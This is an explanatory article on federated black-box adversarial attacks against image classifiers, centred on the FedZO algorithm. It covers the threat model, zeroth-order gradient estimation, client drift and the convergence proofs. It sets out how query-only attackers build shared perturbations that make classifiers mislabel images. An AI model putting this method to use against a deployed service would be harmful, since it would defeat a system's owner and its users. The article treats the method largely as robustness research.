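# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers by federated clients that can only send queries

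## What a federated black-box attack is and what the attackers are assumed to have

In a federated black-box attack, several parties coordinated by a server work out a small change to images that makes an image classifier err. The parties can only send the classifier images and read its answers; they cannot look inside it. The subject combines the study of adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a classifier mislabel them, with federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without handing over their data.

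Suppose that ten parties each hold different photographs of deer, all of which a classifier labels correctly. They want to find one faint pattern that makes the classifier mislabel any of the photographs it is added to, while people can still easily see the deer. No party will show the others its photographs. Fang, Yu and colleagues (2022) simulated almost this experiment in *Communication-Efficient Stochastic Zeroth-Order Optimization for Federated Learning*. They took 4,992 correctly classified deer photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and divided them without overlap among devices. The devices then searched for a common pattern against a classifier that labels 82.3% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly.

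### Perturbations, queries and rounds

The faint pattern is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image chosen to make a classifier give a wrong label. A shared perturbation is one that several parties compute together, whether for a single image or for many at once. A query consists of sending one input to a model and reading its output, so evaluating one image once uses one query. An attacker with black-box access can make queries but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training) or its gradients (the rates at which the output changes as each input value changes).

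How much an attacker learns from a query depends on what the classifier returns. With score access, the attacker receives the classifier's confidence in each class, say 0.70 for deer, 0.20 for horse and the remaining 0.10 spread over the other eight classes. With label access, the attacker receives only the label "deer". If a slight alteration to the image lowers the deer score to 0.69, an attacker with score access learns that the alteration went in a useful direction, while an attacker with label access still receives "deer" and learns almost nothing.

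Attackers with score access turn such replies into an attack loss, which they try to minimize. For each image, Fang and colleagues add two terms. The first is the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, or zero once a wrong class leads. (In the example it starts at 0.50.) The second is the squared size of the visible change, multiplied by a constant that sets how much keeping the change small matters relative to fooling the classifier. The attackers compare the loss at nearby points to estimate its slope from function values alone, which is called a zeroth-order gradient estimate, and then move in the direction that lowers the loss.

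In a federated attack, clients and a server share this work. A client is a party that holds images or a model and sends queries. It receives the current perturbation from the server, improves it over several steps, and sends back the net change. The server averages the clients' changes and sends out the result. This cycle is called a communication round, and the client's steps within it are local updates. McMahan and colleagues introduced this method in 2017 as FedAvg, for training neural networks on data that stays on users' devices. FedAvg averages network weights, whereas the server here averages versions of a perturbation. Local updates reduce communication but risk client drift, in which clients with different images move the perturbation in different directions between exchanges with the server.

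### From one attacker to many

The attack began with a single attacker in 2017, when Chen, Zhang and colleagues published ZOO (zeroth-order optimisation), which estimates a hidden network's gradients from its outputs. The attacker works on the target directly, without first training a substitute network. *ZO-AdaMM* (2019), a paper on a momentum method for black-box optimisation, cites attacks from 2018 that work under harder conditions, with few queries or with access to labels alone.

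Specialists in distributed optimisation, who study how networked machines can minimise a common function, then took up the problem. Sahu and Kar's 2020 article on decentralised methods has black-box attacks in its title. In *Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Stochastic Distributed Nonconvex Optimization*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had ten agents, and later a hundred, attack a hidden classifier of handwritten digits that correctly labelled 99.4% of unaltered test images. The agents worked without a server. Each evaluated its loss at two points per step and exchanged its current perturbation with its neighbours in a randomly generated network. Yi, Zhang and colleagues gave general reasons for distributing the work: large datasets, data that should stay where it is, less traffic to a central machine, and no dependence on one that might fail.

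These reasons have little to do with attacking anything. Related papers suggest that optimisation researchers used the attack mainly as a convenient test problem, because the gradient really is unavailable, the loss is not convex, and anyone can download the classifier. *Accelerated Zeroth-order Algorithm for Stochastic Distributed Nonconvex Optimization* (2021), in which 50 agents attack the digit 0, introduces the task as a "benchmark example" from the optimisation literature. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Coordinate Methods for Decentralized Non-convex Optimization* (2022) presents altered images of the digit 4, the same digit that Yi and colleagues display. This origin partly explains why the later papers are so exact about convergence and say so little about the adversary.

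Fang and colleagues added a central server. They noted that earlier work was mostly peer-to-peer and had every agent communicate after every step. Their algorithm, FedZO, lets each client take several local updates between communications and the server select only some of the clients in a given round. They compared it with the method of Yi and colleagues, which they call DZOPA. Later, Shu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization using Trajectory-Informed Surrogate Gradients*, gave each client its own model to query. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Distributed Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization with Communication Compression*, returned to agents without a server but gave them different digits to attack.

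### One target, or one model per client

Papers in this line use nearly the same words for two different problems.

In version (a) all clients query one target and hold different images. The deer experiment is of this kind. Client n has a loss f_n(x), the average attack loss of the perturbation x over that client's images, and the clients jointly minimise the mean of f_1(x) to f_N(x), where N is the number of clients. The same classifier sits inside every one of these functions. (Since each client counts equally while the number of photographs per client is random, a photograph weighs more in the total if its holder has few others.)

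In version (b), each client can query only its own model, and one perturbation must fool the models jointly. Shu and colleagues used ten neural networks, each trained on a different client's private data. They picked 15 images from CIFAR-10 and looked for a separate perturbation for each image, so all clients share the same image but have different networks.

Shu and colleagues are unclear about what counts as fooling the models jointly. They describe the aim as a wrong answer from the majority of the models, but the procedure as making the averaged output wrong. An attack can meet one criterion without meeting the other. Suppose three models give the true class scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and a single wrong class scores of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9. The averages are about 0.43 and 0.57, so the averaged output is wrong, yet two of the three models are right.

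It is also unclear why version (b) should be a black-box problem, since a client that holds its own network can normally compute the gradient exactly. Shu and colleagues say in general terms that gradients may be inaccessible or take too much computation. That would fit a client that rents its model from a vendor and sees only the interface, but it fits less well with a client that trained the model itself.

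Results from one version do not carry over to the other. In version (a), a party that held all the images could run the whole attack alone, so federation affects speed and privacy but not the underlying task. If every image shows a deer, a change that lowers the deer score on one photograph has a fair chance of lowering it on the next, because both pass through the same network. In version (b), no party could run the attack alone. A change that fools one network may have no effect on another, or may even raise its confidence in the right answer, and the server's average can then be a compromise that fools neither. Evidence that many local updates do no harm in version (a) is therefore weak evidence about version (b). Likewise, success in fitting a perturbation to one image and ten networks is weak evidence that a single pattern can work on thousands of photographs.

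Heterogeneity is the degree to which the clients' loss functions differ. It comes from the images in version (a) and from the models in version (b). Heterogeneity is not always mild in version (a). Wang and colleagues point out that in the usual benchmark, all agents attack the same digit. In their own experiments, each agent can hold a different digit, and the shared perturbation has to work on all of them.

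### The threat model

A threat model is a list of what the attackers can do, what they know and the obstacles they face. The table shows the threat model in each of the two federated papers.

| Question | (a) One target: Fang and colleagues | (b) One model per client: Shu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who cooperates? | N devices, some or all of which take part in a round; 10 or 50 in the experiments | 10 clients |
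| Who runs the server? | A central server without a named owner; it has to side with the attackers | The same |
| What stays private? | Each client's images | Each client's model and training data; every client needs the image under attack |
| What does the model return? | A label or confidence scores, in the description; scores, in the loss | Numerical values, possibly noisy |
| Does the model change? | No: one trained classifier throughout | No: ten trained networks |
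| Is there a query limit? | None mentioned | No cap in the problem statement, but queries count as a cost |
| Does anyone watch the queries? | Not mentioned | Not part of the problem statement |

Fang and colleagues describe the attacker as a standard user who cannot see the model's inner structure and can only query its outputs, as with a cloud service that offers a model through an interface. Their experiments rely on many further assumptions, most of them unstated.

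The first unstated assumption is that attackers can see the model's confidence scores. Fang and colleagues mention labels as a possible reply, but their loss requires the confidence in the true class and in its strongest rival, which labels don't provide. If an attacker substituted a 1 for the top class and a 0 for the rest, the margin would stay at 1 until the label flipped, so the difference between two nearby points would nearly always be zero. An attacker who sees only labels needs another loss or another method.

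The scores must also be precise. Fang and colleagues probe at a distance of 0.001, which changes the scores very little, so a service that rounded its confidences to two decimals would hide most of the change. Yi and colleagues note that a larger probing distance is better in practice because it makes the two function values easier to tell apart. Shu and colleagues treat the issue more carefully by including random noise in the replies in their problem statement.

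The attackers are also assumed to meet no resistance. With Fang and colleagues' settings, a client makes hundreds of queries for every local update, and the target's owner does not charge for them, cap them, or detect that a user keeps sending slightly altered copies of the same image. The owner also does not retrain or replace the classifier during the search. These experiments ran against a downloaded classifier, so they cannot show whether a commercial service would allow the same attack.

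The clients know more than an ordinary user would. They have the true label of every photograph, and their photographs exclude any that the classifier gets wrong. The photographs also come from the CIFAR-10 training set. An outsider probing a company's model would rarely have images from the standard set used to train such classifiers. It is an open question how well a pattern fitted to these images would work on new photographs.

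Finally, the papers assume that every client follows the protocol. The server takes a plain average of what the clients send, so a single client that sent bad values could spoil the pattern for all of them. The attackers therefore trust one another's reports, yet they refuse to share their images. The papers take this privacy constraint from federated learning, where it has an obvious purpose, and do not explain why attackers would want it.

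### How poisoning differs

In the literature on federated learning, an "attack" by clients more often means poisoning, in which some of the clients training a shared model send corrupt updates to damage it. In *Fabricated Flips* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), for example, the malicious clients have no real data. They generate synthetic images from the current global model, train on them with a misleading label, and submit the result as if it were an honest contribution. On CIFAR-10, the corrupt updates got past each tested defence at least half the time and often cut the model's accuracy by more than half.

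The federated black-box attack leaves the target model unchanged. After the attack, the model still classifies an unaltered photograph of a deer as "deer" for every user, and it misclassifies only images that carry the perturbation. In poisoning, a minority of clients (Huang and colleagues assume no more than half) works against the other clients and the server, whereas in the black-box attack all the clients and the server work together against the target's owner. In version (b), there may be no outside victim.

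Huang and colleagues survey ways a server can protect itself from poisoning, such as taking the median of the updates instead of the mean, discarding outliers, or testing each update against a small reference dataset. None of these helps the owner of a black-box target, because the server that would apply them belongs to the attackers. The owner can only act on the queries and replies, or train a more robust model.

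The term "attack success rate" is misleading because it has two meanings. Huang and colleagues use it for the loss of accuracy that poisoning causes in the global model, but in work on perturbations it means the share of images that end up misclassified. A rate of 50% therefore describes a different result under each definition.

### Testing robustness together

Fang and colleagues present black-box attacks as one way to test whether a classifier is robust, meaning that it gives the same output when noise too faint for a human to notice is added to its input. They also give the standard reasons for keeping data on separate devices, including privacy. They don't connect these two points, but together the points make the most sensible case for a federated attack, which is that it lets parties who cannot pool their images test a classifier's robustness jointly.

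Several hospitals might use the same vendor's classifier for scans and want to know whether a faint pattern, caused by a faulty sensor or an attacker, could make it fail on scans in general. Patient confidentiality prevents them from pooling their scans, and the vendor will not release the weights. This is an example of version (a) in which the privacy constraint arises naturally. Most of the unstated assumptions are also reasonable here, because a vendor who has agreed to the test can supply full scores, lift the query limit and keep the model fixed until the test is over. Version (b) would apply to organisations that have each built a model from their own records and want to learn whether the models share a weakness.

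Information about the images may still leak even though the images stay with the clients. Huang and colleagues note that attackers may be able to reconstruct private training data in ordinary federated learning. Clients here upload changes to a perturbation rather than to a model, but Fang and colleagues do not measure what those uploads reveal. A shared perturbation that works proves that the classifier has a weakness, and anyone with the pattern can check it. If the search finds no such perturbation, the search may simply have been poor, because the clients estimate their gradients from noisy samples and can get stuck in the loss's many local optima.

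## How the clients build one perturbation from queries

FedZO, the algorithm of Fang and colleagues, builds a shared perturbation by comparing the classifier's replies to slightly different images.

### The attack loss

Fang and colleagues write the attack loss for one photograph as

attack loss = max(score of the true class − highest score of any other class, 0) + c × squared distortion

where the scores are the classifier's replies to the altered photograph. To get the squared distortion, a client squares the change in each pixel value and adds up the squares. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d, the number of values in the perturbation, is 3,072.

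When the clients share one perturbation, the cut-off at zero stops them from lowering their average loss by making an already misclassified deer look even more like a horse to the classifier while other photographs stay correctly classified. A misclassified photograph adds only its distortion to the loss, and reducing that distortion draws the perturbation back towards zero. The search therefore tends to leave photographs only just on the wrong side of the border.

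Fang and colleagues set c, the weight on visible change, to 1. If the scores are confidences between 0 and 1, the margin can never exceed 1. On a scale where black and white are 1 apart, changing all 3,072 values by 0.018 (between four and five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) already gives a squared distortion of 1. If a perturbation's average squared distortion across the photographs is higher than that, the distortion penalty outweighs any possible reduction in the margin.

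This kind of loss comes from work on a single attacker with full access to the network. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven ways to express "the classifier gives the wrong label" as a quantity to minimise. Their formula multiplies the margin by c, whereas FedZO multiplies the distortion by c, so a larger c makes their attack more forceful but makes FedZO's perturbation fainter. They also used 20 rounds of bisection to find a suitable c for each image. The placement makes no difference at c = 1, but using one fixed value for thousands of photographs is cruder than searching for a value for each image.

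Their comparison also shows a weakness in the loss as Fang and colleagues describe it. A network first computes raw class scores, called logits, and then converts them into confidences that add up to 1. On handwritten digits, with the tanh transform described below, attacks using a margin between logits succeeded every time. Attacks using a margin between confidences succeeded 80% of the time for the easiest wrong class to target and 18% of the time for the hardest. Confidences barely change while a network is nearly certain. For a related loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one millionth at the original image and about one half at the nearest adversarial one. An attacker who must estimate the slope from differences between replies would find such a small slope at the original image very hard to detect.

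Dang and Li (2026), in *Federated Zeroth-Order Optimization with Direction Aggregation and Variance Reduction*, use the same loss with logits. An outsider who receives only confidences can still compute this version, because the difference between the logarithms of two confidences equals the difference between their logits. However, a logit margin is not capped at 1, so c = 1 permits more visible change than it does with confidences. Dang and Li also report only the margin term as "attack loss", so their figures cannot be compared directly with those of Fang and colleagues.

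### Keeping the pixels in range

Adding the same numbers to every photograph would push some pixels past white or below black. Fang and colleagues avoid this with the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. They scale pixel values to run from −½ (black) to ½ (white). If z is a pixel value and x is the corresponding value in the perturbation, the altered pixel is

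½ tanh(tanh⁻¹(2z) + x)

The client uses the inverse of tanh to map the pixel values onto the real line, adds x, and then applies tanh to bring the result back into range. Every x therefore gives a valid image, so the clients can search without constraints.

The same x changes different pixels by different amounts. With x = 0.1, a mid-grey pixel moves from 0 to 0.050, but a bright pixel at 0.45 moves only to 0.459. A pure black or pure white pixel, such as one in an overexposed sky, does not move at all, because it lies infinitely far out on the stretched line. Dang and Li explicitly hold such pixels fixed, while Carlini and Wagner adjust the scaling slightly to avoid the infinity. The clients therefore share the same x, but the visible pattern varies from one photograph to the next.

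An alternative to tanh is clipping, which resets any out-of-range value to the nearest limit. Carlini and Wagner tried it in two forms. Clipping after each step interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss creates flat regions where the search can get stuck, because slightly changing a pixel that is far past white doesn't change the classifier's output. Their results favour tanh only modestly. With the logit margin and a target class of average difficulty, all three methods always succeeded, and the mean distance between original and altered image was 3.47 for tanh, 3.41 for clipping after each step and 4.11 for clipping inside the loss.

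Tanh keeps the image valid but does not keep the perturbation faint. Dang and Li also limit each x to the range from −1 to 1, but x = 1 moves a mid-grey pixel by 97 brightness steps out of 255. The attack therefore relies on the distortion term to keep the perturbation faint.

### From two replies to a gradient

If the perturbation were a single number x, a client could estimate the slope of the loss by evaluating the loss at x and x + μ and dividing the difference by the probing distance μ. Repeating this for each of the perturbation's 3,072 values would take thousands of queries per image, so FedZO's clients change all the values at once.

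A client draws a random direction v, which is a list of d numbers whose squares add up to 1, with every direction equally likely. Writing f for the loss, it computes

estimate = (d / μ) × [f(x + μv) − f(x)] × v

Dividing the difference by μ gives the slope along v. Multiplying that slope by v gives a vector that is roughly the projection of the gradient onto v. The average of these projections over all directions points the same way as the gradient but is only 1/d as long, so multiplying by d restores the length.

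Both evaluations have to use the same image. Two different images might have margins of 0.5 and 0.3 for reasons unrelated to the perturbation, and dividing their difference of 0.2 by μ = 0.001 would produce a false slope of 200.

For example, the loss f = x₁² + 3x₂ has the value 7 and the gradient (2, 3) at the point (1, 2). The client does not know the gradient, so it probes at a distance of μ = 0.01 in two directions.

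| Direction v | Loss at the probe | Change divided by μ | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 7.036036 | 3.6036 | (4.324, 5.766) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 6.998064 | −0.1936 | (−0.310, 0.232) |
| Average of the two | | | (2.007, 2.999) |

The average of the two estimates is almost exact, though each is poor alone. The two directions are perpendicular, so together they capture the whole two-dimensional gradient. The remaining error of (0.007, −0.001) comes from the curvature of x₁² over the distance of 0.01. Dang and Li query both x + μv and x − μv, which cancels that error and gives exactly (2, 3) here.

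Subtracting f(x) is essential in practice. Without it, the first direction would give an estimate about 1,407 units long instead of 7.2. The mean would be the same, because opposite directions cancel, but a client would need an enormous number of probes before they nearly cancelled.

### Why the estimate is biased

The mean of the estimate over all random directions is the exact gradient of a slightly different function, which Fang and colleagues call a locally averaged version of the loss. Its value at x is the average of f over a ball of radius μ around x.

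Values on the surface of the ball are enough because, when the ball shifts slightly, it gains points at the front and loses points at the back, while the points in between stay inside. The change in the average therefore depends only on the values of f at the surface, each weighted by how directly that part of the surface faces the movement. The factor d/μ in the estimate is the ratio of the ball's surface area to its volume.

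A smoothed loss generally has a different gradient from the original. For f = x³ in one dimension, the true slope at x = 1 is 3. With a probing distance of 0.5, the probe to the right gives 4.75 and the probe to the left gives 1.75. Their mean is 3.25, and further queries at the same distance will never bring it down to 3. This persistent error is the bias. With μ = 0.01 it shrinks to 0.0001. More generally, if the gradient of f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bias is at most Lμ. (The two-variable example has no bias at all. Its error of 0.007 comes from the choice of two particular directions and would cancel over all of them.)

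Smoothing also gives the loss a gradient everywhere, which is why Dang and Li base their analysis on the averaged loss. The original attack loss has kinks where the margin reaches zero and where one rival class overtakes another, and it has no gradient at those points.

### How large the errors are

Fang and colleagues use b₂ = 20 random directions for each gradient estimate, which span only a small part of the 3,072-dimensional space. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2018) shows that with q random directions in d dimensions, the squared error is of the order of (q + d)/q times the squared length of the gradient. For q = 20 that factor is about 155, so the typical error is about twelve times as long as the gradient. The estimate points about 85 degrees away from the true gradient, which is barely better than a random guess.

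The search can still work because the random errors partly cancel over many steps, while the small correct component adds up. If ten clients each take 20 local updates, together they use 4,000 random directions in one communication round, more than there are values in the perturbation. If all clients had the same gradient and it hardly changed during the round, the error in their averaged movement would be somewhat shorter than the gradient, instead of twelve times as long.

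Liu and colleagues also describe a systematic alternative that changes each value separately, querying once with it raised by μ and once with it lowered by μ. This removes the error due to random directions and leaves only the error due to μ. For one CIFAR-10 image, it takes 6,144 queries per estimate, while 20 random directions take 21.

The second sampling error comes from the images. Each client averages over b₁ = 25 randomly chosen photographs instead of all those it holds, and an unlucky choice gives an unrepresentative slope. With 25 images and 20 directions, a client obtains 500 differences per estimate. The algorithm of Fang and colleagues reuses the same 20 directions for every image, so these differences are not independent. If all 25 images had the same gradient, every image after the first would add no information about the directions the client never tried. Their convergence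 proof nevertheless divides the variance by b₁b₂, as if all 500 differences were independent.

Dang and Li's bound has a separate term for each of the two sources of error. For B images and Q shared directions, it is proportional to 1/B + Cd/Q, where C is a constant, so using more images reduces only the first term. With the settings of Fang and colleagues, d/b₂ is about 154, whereas d/(b₁b₂) is about 6, so their formula understates the directional error by a factor of 25.

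Dang and Li fix this by pairing each sampled image with its own random direction, which makes every difference an independent measurement. More simply, a client with FedZO's settings could keep its 25 images and draw 20 new directions for each one. It would then explore 500 directions instead of 20 with the same number of queries, since either way it evaluates each image once at x and 20 times at nearby points.

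The probing distance μ involves a different trade-off. A large μ increases the bias, but Liu and colleagues point out that when μ is too small, noise in the system can swamp the difference between function values. This problem is severe in high dimensions, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. If the gradient has length 1, a probe at μ = 0.001 typically changes one photograph's loss by about 0.00002, so even scores given to four decimals would usually be unchanged. Any error in the difference is multiplied by d/μ, which is about three million.

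Imprecision in the images causes the same trouble. Ordinary image files store only 256 brightness levels, and a probe at μ = 0.001 typically moves each pixel by less than 1/400 of the step between levels. Saving the probe as such a file would leave most pixels unchanged and move a few by a whole step. Carlini and Wagner ignore the levels during their search and round once at the end, which they say degrades the result slightly. That works for an attacker who computes gradients inside the network, but a client that has to submit every probe as an ordinary image file would need a much larger μ. Dang and Li use μ = 0.01, which is ten times the value in FedZO but still moves each pixel by far less than one step.

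### One round of FedZO

In each communication round, the server picks M of the N clients at random. Each chosen client makes H local updates. For each update, it draws new images and new directions, computes the averaged estimate, multiplies it by the learning rate η and subtracts the result from its copy of the perturbation. Fang and colleagues set η to 0.001 in the attack.

The client then uploads only its displacement, which is the perturbation it ends with minus the one it received. The server adds the average of the M displacements to the old perturbation.

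The two-variable example can illustrate one small round, with H = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1. Client one has the estimate (2.007, 2.999), so it moves by (−0.201, −0.300). Client two holds other images, and its loss is 3x₂ − x₁. Its estimate is (−1, 3), so it moves by (0.100, −0.300). The server averages the two displacements and gets (−0.050, −0.300).

Averaging preserves the full movement in the second value, where the clients agree, and cancels most of the movement in the first, where they disagree. In an attack on photographs, a change that fools the classifier on one client's images but makes it more confident on another's will largely disappear from the average, while a change that works on both will accumulate. If the server had picked only client one for this round, the first value would have moved by −0.201, and client two could not have offset that movement until a later round.

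### Client drift

With one local update per round, both clients measure their slopes at the same point, and the average of those slopes is the slope of the joint loss. This no longer holds with several local updates, because each client measures its later slopes at the point its own earlier updates produced.

The first value in the example, x₁, shows the problem. Client one's loss is lowest at x₁ = 0, while client two's keeps falling as x₁ grows. Their average loss is lowest at x₁ = 0.5. Both clients start at x₁ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1. To isolate the problem, suppose they know their gradients exactly.

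| Local updates in the round | Client one ends at | Client two ends at | Average | Result if they had averaged after every update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 1.100 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.328 | 1.500 | 0.914 | 0.795 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 2.000 | 1.054 | 0.674 |

At the common starting point, client one's slope is twice as steep as client two's, and moving left would reduce the joint loss. After ten local updates, however, the average is farther from 0.5 than when the round began. Client one's steps shrink as it approaches its own minimum, while client two's stay the same size, so client two's updates dominate the average.

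Running more rounds does not fix this. With ten local updates per round, the average settles near 1.12 instead of 0.5. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 makes it settle near 0.55, because the clients then move too little for their slopes to change much. Fang and colleagues prove a bound with the same dependence. If the learning rate is small enough, the average squared distance between the clients' copies and the perturbation the server sent out grows at most in proportion to (ηH)². Doubling the number of local updates therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate to keep the clients equally close together. The convergence analysis covers how many local updates the proofs allow.

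The clients' copies of the perturbation also drift apart by chance, since even two clients with identical photographs would draw different images and directions for each update. These random differences tend to cancel when the server averages many clients, but averaging does not remove the systematic drift caused by heterogeneity. Dang and Li have clients upload the average of their gradient estimates instead of the final displacement, but they also have to account for estimates made at different points.

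### What the server sees

The server has the current perturbation and receives one displacement of 3,072 numbers from each participating client. In this algorithm, clients do not send the server their photographs, labels, classifier scores or the directions they tried.

Fang and colleagues observe that the server needs only the average of the clients' displacements. They design a wireless version in which the clients transmit at the same time and their radio signals add up, so the server receives a noisy sum. They do this to save radio spectrum, but it would also hide individual contributions. Each client must still first report the squared length of its displacement so that the server can set the transmission power.

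Neither version has a proof of privacy, and the theorems of Fang and colleagues cover only convergence. A displacement is a noisy summary of how the loss slopes on one client's images, so it depends on those images. The tanh transform also leaves a specific trace of them, because black and white pixels do not respond to the perturbation, which makes the true gradient zero wherever all of a client's photographs are pure black or pure white. The random directions add a lot of noise that obscures this trace, but the noise was not designed to protect the images, and a server could remove part of it by averaging a client's uploads over many rounds.

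Clients can also learn about each other's uploads. In the two-client example, client one can recover exactly what client two uploaded by subtracting the old perturbation from the new one, doubling the result and subtracting its own displacement. With ten or fifty clients, the same method gives only the sum of the other clients' displacements. To work out what one client uploaded, all the others would have to share their displacements.

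## What the convergence proofs say about local updates, clients and image size

Fang and colleagues prove that FedZO finds a perturbation where the gradient of the clients' joint loss is small. A point where the gradient is zero is stationary, meaning no tiny change to the perturbation would noticeably lower the loss. Near-stationarity is the usual goal when a loss has many local minima, because finding the lowest one is generally infeasible. The proof relates the remaining gradient to image size and the numbers of clients, rounds, local updates and queries.

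### The assumptions behind FedZO's guarantee

The proof makes four assumptions. First, the joint loss is bounded below, which holds for the attack loss because neither its margin term nor its distortion term can be negative. Second, the loss on each image is smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L, the smoothness constant, per unit of distance. Third, the mean squared length of the gradients for a client's individual images is at most a fixed multiple of the squared length of the client's gradient, plus a constant σ_g². Fourth, the squared distance between a client's gradient and the joint gradient is at most a fixed multiple of the squared length of the joint gradient, plus a constant σ_h².

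The constant σ_h² measures heterogeneity in the theory. In the drift example with two clients, the joint slope in x₁ is zero at x₁ = 0.5, but client one's slope there is 1 and client two's is −1, so σ_h² has to be at least 1. If every client's loss were flat at the same points, σ_h² could be zero.

### The rate, factor by factor

When all N clients take part in every round and the learning rate η is small enough, Fang and colleagues obtain

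smallest expected squared gradient in T rounds ≤ 4Δ/(ηHT) + 24ηLσ²/N + (d/12 + 5)L²μ²

where Δ is the height of the starting loss above its lower limit and σ² combines the sampling errors. The part with Δ shrinks as the clients take more steps. The part with σ² is noise, which a lower learning rate or more clients would reduce. The part with μ comes from probing at a distance, and with FedZO's settings it is only about 0.00026L².

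A high learning rate reduces the Δ part and raises the noise. Fang and colleagues balance the two by setting η to √(Nb₁b₂/(dHT)), and they let μ shrink as the sampling grows. The whole bound is then of the order of

√(d / (N H T b₁ b₂))

provided that b₁b₂, the number of differences per estimate, is no larger than d. Quadrupling the local updates H halves this bound, and so does quadrupling the clients, the rounds or the differences per estimate. The bound applies to the squared gradient, however, so halving the guaranteed length of the gradient takes sixteen times the sampling.

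Larger images, by contrast, increase the bound. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, which makes the bound seven times as large. Restoring the old bound requires 49 times the sampling, for instance seven times as many rounds with seven times as many differences per estimate. Fang and colleagues also show that d disappears from the rate once b₁b₂ exceeds d, but each local update on the larger images would then need more than 150,528 differences.

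Quadrupling the number of local updates, H, halves the bound only if the learning rate, η, is also halved. In their attack experiments, Fang and colleagues kept η at 0.001 for every H. Under the theorem, quadrupling H at a fixed η cuts the Δ part of the bound to a quarter and leaves the noise part unchanged. The clients therefore make faster early progress, but the gradient they are guaranteed to reach in the end is no smaller.

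Fang and colleagues give a rate of √(d/T) for a single attacker and √(d/(NT)) for the serverless method of Yi and colleagues, both when each gradient estimate uses one difference. FedZO therefore needs 1/H as many communications as the serverless method to reach the same accuracy. It is slower by a factor of √d than FedAvg, which uses real gradients.

### Where differences between clients enter

In the bound for full participation, the combined sampling error is

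σ² = 3(1 + c_g d/(b₁b₂))σ_h² + dσ_g²/(b₁b₂)

where c_g, which is at least 1, is the multiple in the assumption about a client's images. With 25 images and 20 directions, d/(b₁b₂) is about 6.1, so σ_h² enters with a weight of at least 21.

Heterogeneity among clients adds noise here even without drift. At a good shared perturbation, the clients' gradients cancel in the average, but each client's own gradient can still be large. The error of a zeroth-order estimate grows with the size of the gradient being estimated, so each client adds noise in proportion to how much its gradient differs from the others. If clients had exact gradients, they would not add this noise, and their differences would cancel completely after a single local update.

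FedZO's reuse of the same 20 directions for all 25 images has its largest harmful effect here. If the variance calculation accounts for this reuse, the factor on σ_h² is d/b₂ instead of d/(b₁b₂), and its weight rises from 21 to more than 460. The noise due to σ_g² still falls with b₁b₂. *HO-FL* (2026), which combines real gradients with zeroth-order estimates in federated learning, cites Fang and colleagues for a purely zeroth-order rate of √((1 + d/q)/T). If q is the number of random directions, as is usual in this literature, that rate does not include the number of images.

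When the server picks only M of the N clients, the bound gains another term, 36ηHLσ_h²/M. This term grows with H because the chosen clients take all H steps before updates from other clients can correct theirs. In the drift example, the server ends the round at 0.8 or 1.1 after one local update, depending on which client it picks, and at 0.107 or 2.0 after ten.

With the learning rate that Fang and colleagues prescribe, this selection error is of order √(b₁b₂H/(dMT)), which is Hb₁b₂/d times the main rate. Ignoring constants, the selection error therefore dominates once H exceeds d/(b₁b₂), and more local updates then make the bound worse. Their theory includes this limit on H, which is about six at their settings, but their experiments with 5, 10 or 25 of 50 clients use H = 20.

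### The limit on local updates, and the experiment it leaves out

The theorem for full participation holds only if the learning rate satisfies three upper limits. At FedZO's settings, the tightest is

η ≤ 2/(NH²L)

The proof requires a lower learning rate when there are more clients because it keeps drift error below the sampling noise. Averaging over more clients reduces the noise but not the systematic part of the drift, so the learning rate must fall to reduce the drift. The proof needs this limit to show that the convergence rate improves steadily with N, but a run that exceeds it may still converge.

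Fang and colleagues tested different values of H with 10 clients and η = 0.001. With these settings, only losses with a small smoothness constant satisfy the limit.

| Local updates per round (H) | Largest L compatible with the theorem |
|---|---|
| 5 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0.08 |

They do not measure L, so they have not shown that the guarantee covers any of these runs. For H = 50 it almost certainly does not. If a perturbation turns one photograph into a plain grey square, the classifier presumably does not label the square "deer", so the margin term is zero and the loss is just the distortion. Near that perturbation, the gradient of the distortion changes by 0.5 per unit of distance, so L is at least 0.5, about six times the permitted value. At H = 20, the distortion alone is enough to bring L up to the permitted value.

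Combining the limit with the prescribed learning rate gives a largest permitted H on the order of (dT/(b₁b₂))^(1/3)/N or T/N, whichever is smaller. Doubling the number of local updates therefore requires eight times as many rounds. If all constants were 1, ten clients would need about 20,000 rounds before H = 5 was allowed and about 20 million before H = 50 was. These figures are rough because the real constants depend on L and on the noise.

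A larger d raises the limit on the number of local updates. It makes the gradient estimates noisier, which calls for a lower learning rate, and clients then drift apart less because their steps are shorter. Fang and colleagues point out that FedZO can therefore take more local updates than FedAvg.

For the noisy radio sum to leave the convergence rate unchanged, the wireless version also needs 8 × (clients transmitting) × (minimum received signal-to-noise ratio) to be at least NH. In the experiment with the clearest signal, N is 50, H is 20 and the ratio is 0.64, so even if all 50 clients transmitted, the product would be 256 rather than the required 1,000. That run still did about as well as one without radio noise, which suggests that these theorems' conditions are much stricter than the algorithm needs.

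### Why the attack loss breaks the smoothness assumption

A more basic problem than the size of L is that no finite L holds for the attack loss, because its slope jumps where the margin reaches zero.

Suppose a perturbation has a single value x, and a photograph's margin starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.6 per unit of x. With a distortion weight of c = 0.2, the loss is

max(0.5 − 0.6x, 0) + 0.2x²

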